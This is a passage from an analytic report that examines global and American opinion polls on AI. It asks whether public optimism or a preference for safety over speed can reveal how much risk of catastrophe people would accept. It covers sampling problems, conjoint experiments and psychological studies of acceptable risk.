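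In 2021, Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% said mostly help and 28% said mostly harm. Eastern Asia was the most hopeful region, with 57% expecting mostly help and 13% mostly harm. The foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 51% in Eastern Africa expected mostly harm.

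These figures predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the question under the 2019 and 2021 polls but not the 2023 or 2025 polls. The low Southeast Asian optimism that Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy attributed to the 2024 World Risk Poll therefore probably dates from 2021 or earlier, which makes it a poor comparison for the Malaysian figure from 2026.

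### Which inputs the questions inform

The table compares the main questions with the models' required inputs. None of the questions measures a risk cutoff, so the last column lists only the other missing inputs.

| Poll and sample | Question in brief | High and low results | What it informs | What else is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026: 23,532 adults in 32 countries, online | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | Highest in China, India and Indonesia; 38% in the US and Britain | Whether people see a net benefit | Size of the benefit; perceived risk |
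| Ipsos, 2026: same sample | Do they make you excited? Do they make you nervous? | Averages of 51% and 50%; in Britain, 29% and 62% | Feeling | Benefit; perceived risk |
| Ipsos, 2026: same sample | Are AI's potential benefits worth the environmental costs? | 49% agree on average; 49% disagree in Britain | Willingness to accept one named cost | Size of the benefit and the cost; perceived risk |
| Pew Research Center, 2025: national samples in 25 countries, many by phone | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | More excited: 29% in Israel, 9% in Canada | Feeling | Benefit; perceived risk |
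| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25: over 48,000 people in 47 countries | Do you accept the use of AI? | 84% in emerging economies, 65% in advanced ones | Feeling about present uses | Size of the benefit; perceived risk |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2021: 125,000 people in 121 countries, Gallup interviews | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years? | Help: 57% in Eastern Asia. Harm: 51% in Eastern Africa | Direction of the expected effect | Size of the effect; chance of catastrophe |

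The question about help and harm comes closest to the expected benefit in the models because it is about the whole country and a fairly distant future, but an economist could not use it to estimate how much richer or healthier people expect to become.

### Extinction and probability

None of these questions mentions human extinction or states a probability of catastrophe. The evidence is most complete for the World Risk Poll, because Lloyd's Register Foundation publishes the questions from all four waves. Its only related questions are the one on help and harm and one on whether people would feel safe in a driverless car. The AI questions Pew released from its 2025 survey cover awareness, feelings and trust in regulators, but this list is incomplete because Pew published some of the survey's other questions separately. The questions in Ipsos' international and British summaries are about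 products, work, the economy, trust and the environment. The summary by Gillespie and colleagues does not include extinction among the public's concerns.

Pollsters could ask people around the world how likely they think a catastrophe is. In 2019, the World Risk Poll had people rate their chances of drowning, being in an airplane accident or being struck by lightning in the next two years, on a scale from 0 to 10. It also tested whether they knew that 10% is the same as 1 out of 10, which people would need to know to answer a question about a 10% risk of extinction. A similar rating for AI would measure perceived risk at least roughly, but not the risk cutoff.

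Some people worry about losing control of AI, even though these polls include no such questions. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported on an international poll by the research company Public First in which many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. A person with this fear who answers the Ipsos question has to decide whether it counts as a drawback of products and services. Two equally afraid people could decide differently and so give opposite answers.

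### Whom online panels leave out

Many Indonesians had heard nothing about AI when Pew surveyed them in 2025. In the Ipsos online poll, 89% of Indonesians said they had a good understanding of what AI is. In India, 82% told Ipsos the same, but only 46% had told Pew that they had heard or read even a little about AI. Awareness has grown since Pew's survey, and people may overstate what they know, but gaps this large suggest that the two polls reached different parts of the population.

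An online panel can leave out far more people in a poor country than in a rich one, including much of the rural population, many older people and most of the very poor. The study by Gillespie and colleagues may have a similar problem. In the emerging economies it covered, 80% of respondents said they regularly used AI, compared with 58% in the advanced ones, which would be surprising if the sample included many people without internet access.

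For the World Risk Poll, Gallup used in-person and phone interviews to reach people whom online surveys miss. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), interviewers went door to door in 93 countries in 2025. They started at a point chosen by a supervisor and tried every third household, where they listed everyone aged 15 or over and usually had a computer pick one person at random. Translators put the questionnaire into more than 130 languages. Gallup interviewed people by phone in 46 other countries. In China, however, it used an opt-in web panel with quotas for age, gender, region and education, so even this poll provides no independent check on how China's offline population differs from the people who answer online surveys.

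Leaving out poorer people probably makes some answers more favourable. Across the 32 Ipsos countries, 70% of high-income workers said AI had saved them time, compared with 54% of low-income workers. The World Risk Poll also found that lower-income people and countries were the most wary of AI, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found the opposite pattern between emerging and advanced economies. Sampling probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the two studies are more than three years apart and the word "robots" in the World Risk Poll's question may have alarmed people.

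Jones predicts that poorer people would accept more risk, and this applies most strongly to people such as a farmer who can barely feed his family. In a poor country, an online panel mostly reaches people who are better off than he is. A favourable result from India or Indonesia may therefore be weak evidence of his views, even if we could treat optimism as willingness to take a risk.

National averages also hide most of the disagreement about AI. In the 29-country survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and differences among people in the same country accounted for the rest. The Philippines, a lower-income Asian country, had the highest level of concern about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. We can infer little about what people think of AI from where they live, and a single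 risk cutoff for each country could be just as misleading as a national average.

### A question that names a cost

The 2026 Ipsos survey has one question that looks more like a tradeoff, which is whether the potential benefits of AI are worth its environmental costs. On average, 49% agreed and a little under 40% disagreed. People in Western Europe and English-speaking countries were more likely to disagree, and 49% of respondents in Britain disagreed.

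This is the closest these polls come to a question about catastrophe, because it names something people would have to give up. Respondents have to consider the environment, which they could ignore when asked about drawbacks in general. A smaller share agreed with this statement (49%) than saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services (55%). Mentioning a loss may have made some people less favourable, but the gap is only weak evidence of that because the two statements also describe the benefits differently.

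The question still leaves respondents to guess how large the benefits and harms would be. One woman might agree because she thinks AI will cure cancer, even though she expects its data centres to cause serious pollution. Her brother might expect only better chatbots, but agree because he thinks data centres do hardly any harm. Both agree, but only she is willing to accept serious harm. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google in 21 countries, people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects, but that question didn't specify the size of the benefits or harms either.

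People might also answer differently about extinction than about environmental damage. Environmental damage is already happening and builds up gradually, and governments can limit it with cleaner electricity or stricter rules. Extinction might never happen, but it would be irreversible. A survey would need to replace "environmental costs" with "a 1% chance of human extinction" and "potential benefits" with a definite gain, such as doubled incomes or ten more years of healthy life, to show whether the highest risk people would accept for that gain is above or below 1%.

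## Can a risk cutoff be inferred from optimism?

The global polls contain no such question, so an analyst who wants risk cutoffs for many countries might try to infer them from existing answers. This requires an assumption about how people decide. A reasonable one, which matches the economic models, is that people support building advanced AI if they think the chance of catastrophe is below their cutoff and oppose it if they think the chance is higher.

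If that is right, supporters perceive a risk below their cutoff, and opponents perceive one above theirs. The analyst still doesn't know how far the perceived risk is from the cutoff, and usually doesn't know either number.

### An optimist who accepts less risk

Anna thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI causes human extinction, and she would accept up to 1% for the benefits she expects. Ben thinks the chance is 20%, and he would accept up to 10% for the same benefits. Anna supports AI because 0.1% is below her cutoff, and Ben opposes it because 20% is above his. A pollster would count her as an optimist and him as a pessimist, even though her cutoff is a tenth of his.

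If new research convinced both of them that the chance was 5%, Ben would start supporting AI, and Anna would start opposing it because 5% is more than she accepts. A country full of people like Anna could therefore turn against AI quickly after a frightening accident, even though its polls had been very favourable.

If someone supports AI and thinks it carries no risk of extinction, we can't infer their cutoff from their support. They would give the same answer whether their cutoff was 50% or one in a million. Even a person who would refuse any chance of extinction, as some of the cancer patients refused any added risk of early death, can be enthusiastic about AI if they have never considered that it could kill everyone. Many of the Indonesians and Kenyans who had heard nothing about AI before Pew's interviewers described it may have been in this position.

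### Asking the same person two questions

A survey could ask people whether they support AI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. A supporter's perceived risk would be a lower bound on their cutoff, and an opponent's would be an upper bound. We could infer from their answers that Anna's cutoff is above 0.1% and Ben's is below 20%, but not which of them accepts more risk.

With answers from many people, an analyst could put bounds on the share whose cutoff is above a given level. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 respondents support AI, and 60 of these supporters think the chance of extinction is more than 5%. Of the 400 opponents, 100 think it is less than 5%. Those 60 supporters (6% of all respondents) must have a cutoff above 5%, and those 100 opponents (10%) must have one below it. The other 84% could be on either side. The true share with a cutoff above 5% could therefore be anywhere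 from 6% to 90%, but an analyst who treated support as acceptance of a 5% risk would put it at 60%.

Supporters who see a serious danger and opponents who see hardly any narrow this range the most. If nearly all supporters think AI is safe, nearly all the lower bounds will be close to zero, however many supporters there are.

The bounds also depend on both questions being about the same technology. A man might say he supports AI because he likes his translation app, then give a 10% chance of extinction because he is thinking of a future system he wants governments to ban. His answers would seem to show that he accepts a 10% risk. A woman might support AI development at home only because she expects other countries to build dangerous systems anyway. She has compared two worlds that both contain the risk, so her answer doesn't show that she would choose that risk over a world without advanced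 AI.

Finally, a bound applies only to the benefit the person has in mind. A woman who expects AI to cure ageing, and supports it even though she sees a 2% risk of catastrophe, may have a cutoff far below 2% if the only benefit is faster economic growth.

### Why people in poorer countries might be more optimistic

An analyst could reply that the pattern across countries is informative even if single answers are not. In the models, poorer people accept more risk, and people in many poorer countries are more favourable to AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which summarises the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Optimism is the dominant emotion in emerging economies, while worry dominates in many advanced ones. If cutoffs were higher in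 poorer countries, and people everywhere perceived the same risk and expected the same gains, the polls would look much like this.

They would also look like this if cutoffs were the same everywhere and people in poorer countries expected more from AI. In Charles Jones's model, an average American with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 would accept a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth. For 3% growth, which is one percentage point above growth without AI, the same person would accept a 1.5% chance. Two people with identical preferences could therefore disagree about AI. If both thought the chance of extinction was 3%, the one who expected 10% growth would support AI and the one who expected 3% growth would oppose it. Yet if a survey stated the benefit, both would accept the same risk.

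The hopeful person does have a higher cutoff for AI as they imagine it. But an economist who used that cutoff in a growth model would count the benefit twice, because the model already includes a forecast of how much AI will raise growth.

There is good evidence that expected gains differ between countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), which covers an earlier round of the AI Monitor in 30 countries, reports that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will benefit their economies, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found that Americans were the most likely of people in 32 countries to think AI would make their economy worse, and were also among the more nervous and less excited. These comparisons are between countries, so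 they don't prove that the same individuals are both hopeful about the economy and excited about AI, but differences in expected gains can explain the pattern without any difference in risk cutoffs.

A hopeful economic outlook can even go with a lower cutoff. People whose incomes have risen quickly for decades may assume that new technology will make them richer still, which could raise their country's score in optimism polls. But if they expect rapid growth with or without AI, the risk they would accept is lower under Charles Jones's formula.

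Changes over time also suggest that poll answers reflect what people expect from AI. Britons have become less favourable to AI products since 2023, and the share who are excited by them fell by eight percentage points in the last year. Britons' wealth and attachment to life are unlikely to have risen enough in that time to explain the change. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype, since only 35% of Britons feel that it has profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. If so, people changed their minds about the benefits, and their risk cutoffs for a stated benefit may have stayed the same.

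### Seeing less risk or minding it less

People in more optimistic countries may also think AI is safer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. If that trust makes a disaster seem unlikely to them, they can support AI even if their risk cutoff is very low.

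The psychologists Weber and Hsee (1998) found a similar explanation for a difference between countries in financial decisions. In *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception but Cross-cultural Similarities in Attitudes*, they asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for risky financial options. By the usual economic measure, the Chinese respondents were significantly less averse to risk than the Americans, but this was mainly because they thought the options were less risky. Once Weber and Hsee took this into account, attitudes towards risk looked similar across the countries. An economist who saw only the prices would have mistaken the difference in perceived risk for a difference in attitudes towards risk.

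Such differences can persist even when everyone sees the same odds. *Cross-cultural differences in risk perception* compared how students in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and a group of Taiwanese security analysts, rated the riskiness of the same money lotteries. Ratings differed by nationality, but analysts and students gave similar ones. Both studies show that a higher willingness to gamble in one country can come from perception alone, though losing money is very different from human extinction and neither study covers the poorest countries. The AI polls don't measure how people perceive catastrophe.

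Comparing people within one country removes some of these problems because they share a government and an economy. If support for AI measured cutoffs and the models were right about income, poorer Americans should be more supportive than richer ones. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. After adjusting for education, use of AI tools and several attitudes, they found that poorer respondents were slightly more supportive of developing AI, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Higher earners were a little more worried about specific uses of AI, such as robots that recommend cancer treatment.

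This test is weak because incomes vary less within the United States than between the United States and Indonesia, and adjusting for education could hide part of the effect of income. But the test does not support the idea that favourable answers come from people who need the money more.

### Risk takers are more supportive

The most direct evidence on individuals comes from a small daily survey of American adults, described in Jason Jones's *Support for AI Development* (2026). Jones, a sociologist (not the economist Charles Jones), has paid for the survey himself since April 2024. Each day his software recruits 11 new people at random from about 90,000 eligible users of Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part.

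Respondents say how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jason Jones scores the seven possible answers from −3 to +3. Respondents also rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Economists often use this question because the answers predict many kinds of risky behaviour fairly well.

Each extra point of willingness to take risks went with 0.203 more points of support (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). This amounts to a difference of about two points in support, a third of the whole range, between people at opposite ends of the risk scale. People who were very willing to take risks tended to agree that AI development should continue, while those who were not at all willing were close to neutral.

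People who are more willing to take risks do tend to be more supportive, but willingness to take risks accounts for only about 8% of the variation in support, judging from the confidence interval and the number of respondents. In a randomly chosen pair of respondents, the more supportive one would be the bigger risk taker about 59% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Part of the link might also reflect other differences between people. Men averaged 1.34 on the support scale and women 0.67, so if men are also more likely to call themselves risk takers, sex would account for some of the link.

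Jason Jones thinks the result means that people see AI as risky, so those more willing to take risks support it more. This is plausible, and it is the best evidence that answers about AI contain some information about attitudes to risk. He also points to research on how innovations spread, in which people who tolerate risk tend to adopt new technology early. If so, risk takers might support AI partly because they enjoy trying new things, without thinking about catastrophe.

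### Why the link is not a cutoff

The figure of 0.203 cannot be turned into a probability of extinction that people would accept. It relates points on an agreement scale to points on a scale of self-rated willingness to take risks. A respondent who scores 8 for willingness to take risks might be thinking of motorcycles, or of leaving a safe job to start a business. We can predict that she will be about one point more supportive of AI than someone who scores 3, but we can't tell from the survey whether she would accept a 1% chance of extinction, a 10% chance, or none.

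A formula from psychology shows what is missing. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe a person's willingness to do something risky as

willingness = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

where b measures how much the person minds risk. Suppose two people both give AI a perceived benefit of 8. One sees a risk of 1 and has a b of 4, and the other sees a risk of 8 and has a b of 0.5. Both end up with a willingness of 4, so they would give the same answer about supporting AI, although the first minds risk eight times as much. To find b, a researcher has to know the perceived benefit and perceived risk as well as the answer.

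The formula also suggests why a person might take risks with, say, money but not with their health. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that differences in how risky or beneficial people think activities are can explain this pattern. A general question about risk may therefore identify people who see little danger in most things. If those people also see little danger in AI, they will support it more, even if their cutoffs are no higher than anyone else's.

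Caution about AI itself also predicts opposition to it poorly. Palm and colleagues asked people whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of agreement went with only 0.07 fewer points of support for developing AI. People at opposite ends of the scale would differ by less than half a point, other things equal. By contrast, each extra point of agreement that Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate went with 0.38 more points of support. So an enthusiast may still want strong precautions, and in other surveys most people who see AI as an opportunity still favor safety.

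Support can also change quickly, while attitudes to risk probably do not. In Jason Jones's survey, support averaged 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. It rose until about April 2025 and then declined by nearly a point a year. From December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. If so, answers depend partly on who is in power, and an analyst who inferred risk cutoffs from them would conclude that, within a few months of an election, Republicans had become more willing than Democrats to risk extinction.

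Jason Jones describes his study as the first to examine how support for AI relates to general trust and willingness to take risks. Both his survey and the one by Palm and colleagues cover only Americans. An international comparison could use the Global Preference Survey (Falk and colleagues, 2018), which measured willingness to take risks, patience and trust in 76 countries, partly by asking people to choose between a certain payment and a lottery. Neither American study uses it, and matching its national scores to the AI polls would leave only a few dozen countries, too few to easily separate willingness to take risks from income, trust in government and hopes for the economy. It would be more useful to ask people in each country the same questions about both risk and AI, although their answers would still show only how the two attitudes are related, not what probability of catastrophe anyone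 accepts.

### Earlier attempts to find acceptable risk

Researchers faced much the same problem with nuclear power. In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed working out acceptable risk from economic and accident data. He reasoned that society had already found a tolerable balance of risks and benefits for familiar technologies, so the death rates people lived with could show what they would accept from a new one. Khlaaf and Myers West report in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that he later recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of ordinary life.

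This method infers acceptance from behaviour, so it works only if people knew the risks and had a real choice. Smokers in the 1940s did not accept the risk of lung cancer in any useful sense, because most of them did not know about it. For AI, there is also no record of past extinctions to compare. Starr's limit covers only the risk to each person, so it leaves out whatever makes a risk of extinction worse than an equal risk of one's own death.

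Khlaaf and Myers West add that Starr thought risk acceptance could not be separated from how people perceive and evaluate risk. They point out that governments and the public have not yet agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI, and they object to AI companies setting it instead. Treating polls about useful products as consent would also avoid deciding what level of risk is tolerable.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some rated the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, and others rated the risk of death. Both groups gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each item was acceptable at its present risk, had to be safer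 or could be riskier, and in the last two cases by what factor. To get an acceptable risk, the researchers divided the perceived risk by that factor if the item had to be safer, and multiplied by it if the item could be riskier.

The result weakly supported the idea that people accept more risk for larger benefits. Perceived benefit and present risk were barely correlated, but acceptable risk tended to be higher for more beneficial items, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013, people ranked the risks and benefits in nearly the same order as in 1978, but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared.

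Inferring acceptable risk from perceived benefit can rank items in the wrong order. In 2013, motor vehicles scored 60 for benefit and 50 for risk, while handguns scored 26 for benefit and 77 for risk. On average, people who had judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable risk of 6.3, but wanted handguns to be only 1.1 times safer, which gives an acceptable risk of 68. The sample was small, and a few extreme answers could have moved the averages a lot, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

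Cars also show that the level of risk people call "acceptable" can differ from their cutoff. Almost nobody who wants cars to be eight times safer has stopped using them. The researchers told participants that a risk was acceptable if making the activity safer would not be worth the cost, so people could call a risk unacceptable simply because they thought reducing it was worth the cost. Similarly, a person who tells a pollster that the risks of AI are unacceptable might still take them if the only alternative were no advanced AI. That person's cutoff would be higher than the answer suggests.

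The kind of risk matters as well. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people's reactions to a risk depended on how much they dreaded it, and that they most dreaded disasters that seem fatal and kill many people at once. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread had even more influence in 2013. Extinction would presumably score as high as possible on these measures. How relaxed someone is about the everyday risks of AI, such as chatbot mistakes, is therefore a poor guide to how they would feel about a catastrophe.

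### Judging risks and benefits from one feeling

An optimist's belief that AI is useful may also affect how dangerous they think it is. Technologies with large risks usually have large benefits, because governments tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. But *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that the more beneficial people think an activity or technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. This link depended on their overall opinion of it. If they liked it, they rated it as both useful and safe.

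In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their general good or bad feeling about a technology as a mental shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. If this is right, people should rely on the feeling more when they have less time to think.

To test this, the researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. Some students had unlimited time, while others had about five seconds for each answer. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and close to zero without it.

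In a second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each one, and rated them again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and did not mention its benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. But across all the texts, when a student changed one rating in the intended direction, the other moved as the theory predicts in only 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and stayed the same in the rest.

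The participants in these experiments were students judging familiar technologies. But people who answer polls about AI rarely deliberate for long either. Half of Jason Jones's respondents finished his six questions in less than two minutes. If poll respondents rely on a general feeling, a favourable answer is more likely to come from someone who thinks AI is safe than from someone who sees a serious danger and accepts it. Reassuring news about safety could then also make people more optimistic about the benefits, without changing the highest risk they would accept.

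The same shortcut limits what researchers could learn by surveying people about both their support for AI and the risk they see in it. Supporters who see a high risk give the most useful lower bounds, but they will be scarce if people who like AI tend to think it is safe. The answers about armies in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such supporters exist for at least some uses of AI.

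## Surveys that make people choose between safety and speed

The usual poll questions let people say they want useful products, fast progress and no accidents. A forced-choice question makes them pick one of two goals, such as safety or speed, but doesn't state how much of each is at stake. Their answers show which goal they put first, which we can't learn from an optimism score.

The most detailed evidence comes from the seven-country survey mentioned earlier. Researchers at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm asked people to place AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", then had them choose between proposals for regulating it.

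### Nine pairs of proposals

In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each adult compared nine pairs of proposals, with three pairs each about AI at work, policing and warfare.

The proposals differed in three features. Each aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would be either national or international. Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

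This is a conjoint experiment, in which a computer sets each proposal's features at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. A woman might have to choose between safety rules that technology firms write for her own country and innovation rules that governments agree on internationally. Researchers can learn little from her choice alone, because she may care only about who writes the rules. But respondents judged 256,302 proposals in total, and the safety proposals had the same mix of regulators and levels (such as national or international) as the innovation proposals. So if people chose the safety proposals more often, the proposals' aim must be the reason.

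People chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 13.4). A safety proposal won its pair about 56% of the time, and an innovation proposal about 44%. These figures understate how often people chose safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same aim in about three pairs out of seven. When the aims differed, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time.

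The result would be the same if everyone chose safety in 61% of those pairs, or if 22% of people always chose it and the rest considered only the other features. It therefore does not mean that 61% of people put safety first.

Whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. People chose government rules 2.9 percentage points more often than rules from technology firms, and international rules 2.9 points more often than national ones. In the researchers' model, people choose even the least popular kind of safety proposal, national rules from technology firms, about 53% of the time, compared with about 47% for the most popular kind of innovation proposal.

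### Large differences between countries

The table gives the preference for safety in each country. The middle column is calculated from the first and covers only pairs in which one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation.

| Country | Preference for safety over innovation, in percentage points | How often safety won against innovation | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) |
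|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.30 |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | 5.28 |
| India | 3.0 | 53% | 4.77 |
| China | 1.3 | 51% | 5.59 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 61% | 5.28 |

The overall figure of 12.5 points weights each country about equally, although China and India have more than three quarters of the seven countries' combined population. If every person counted equally, the preference for safety would be only about 5 points.

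In China, the preference for safety has a p-value of 0.072. If Chinese people had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The calculation uses weights, which count some respondents more than others so that each sample matches the country's mix of ages, genders and levels of education. Without weights, the preference is statistically significant in both China and India. Whichever calculation is right, Chinese respondents had at most a slight preference for safety, since the weighted confidence interval runs from about zero to 2.7 points.

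The result for India is much less certain, with a confidence interval from about zero to 6.2 points. Only 5% of the Indian sample had a low level of education, so the weights count some of these people about 17 times as much as an average respondent. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". People who click without reading choose safety about half the time, which makes any real preference look smaller.

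Careless answering does not explain the Chinese result. In China 69% of respondents passed the attention check, more than in most of the other countries. Chinese respondents also had a strong preference about who should write the rules, choosing government proposals 10.5 points more often than proposals from technology firms, the largest such gap in the study.

China and India are also among the three most favourable countries in the Ipsos poll, while Britain and the United States are among the less favourable. This pattern does not necessarily show that optimists would give up more safety, because people who think AI is fairly safe have less reason to prioritise making it safer, even if they would accept very little danger. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic of the seven groups on the question about opportunity and risk. Some may also think that their government already controls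 AI firms tightly enough, so that a new proposal might as well promote innovation, but neither belief would show how much risk they would accept.

Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any other group that AI requires regulation. This may partly reflect how they use rating scales, since they also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did.

Asking people to choose between proposals removes most of the problem caused by a habit of giving high ratings. Someone who gives every proposal an extra point will still make the same choices, so the researchers treat the choices as their main result. In the ratings, safety proposals scored 0.22 points higher than innovation proposals on average, and the countries came in nearly the same order as they did in the choices. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another also cancels out a habit of rating everything highly.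 Researchers can't do this with a single question about whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, because each person gives only one answer.

### Richer people put less weight on safety

The experiment also contains a rough test of the prediction that poorer people would accept more risk from AI. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among the 1,632 people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among the 6,446 people who had none of these.

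This is the opposite of what we would expect if choosing innovation meant accepting risk for higher living standards. Part of the difference may arise because the Indian and Chinese samples had the largest shares of people with high incomes and high education, and the preference for safety was weakest in those countries. Better-off people may also expect to gain more from innovation, or be less afraid of losing their jobs. Within countries, the forced choices don't support Charles Jones's prediction, but they don't disprove it either, because it concerns a stated benefit and a stated risk of death.

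### Simpler choices in American polls

Most other forced choices come from single questions in polls of Americans. Gallup ran one such poll in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US nonprofit concerned with technological competition. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure.

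Including data security probably made the first option more attractive, since someone who cares only about the privacy of medical records would have good reason to choose it. The option was also about keeping rules, which is easier to accept than adding new ones. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind.

Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that people had become less optimistic about what AI would do for the economy, productivity and jobs, while trust in AI stayed low. The summary has no new result on whether people prefer safety or speed.

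Responses to a similar question in September 2026 suggest that opinion has not changed much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted companies to slow down.

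A larger share of people chose speed when they had fewer alternatives. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to take their time and build AI properly from the start, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if they made mistakes along the way. The poll surveyed 2,123 adults, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that most people in every generation chose the slower option, including 91% of baby boomers but only 63% of millennials.

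The Axios Harris question includes the word "mistakes", which people use for things they can learn from and correct. A programmer might choose speed because she has seen companies release faulty software and fix it a week later. We can infer little from her answer about whether she would accept a mistake that nobody could survive.

One poll does mention risk in its option for faster progress. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% of US voters in March 2025 preferred strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules even if they increased AI risk. Of the people in these polls, those 20% probably come closest to accepting extra risk for faster progress. We don't know how much extra risk they had in mind, or whether they were thinking of biased decisions, fraud or the end of humanity.

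Some pollsters present the downside of caution as falling behind another country rather than as slower progress. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority wanted stricter regulation even if it might let China take the lead.

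These questions make the drawbacks of caution look larger, but they also introduce a second danger. Someone who thinks Chinese leadership in AI would threaten his safety might choose rapid progress because he wants to be safe. He would give the same answer as someone who wants higher incomes, for nearly opposite reasons.

### Ranking several priorities

In April 2025, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, and the polling firm Glocalities asked 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States to choose the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect most. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that human rights came first in every country, followed overall by economic well-being and national security. Innovation was also a fairly common choice, especially in Japan, South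 Africa and the United States.

This is a weaker test than a choice between two goals, because a respondent could choose both human rights and innovation. It does show that people want AI regulation to protect economic well-being, among other things. A worker who chooses economic well-being may be worried about losing his job, whereas in the growth models AI's economic effect is a gain. AlgoSoc also asked whether people agreed with several statements about regulation. Respondents opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions but wanted rules only for high-risk systems.

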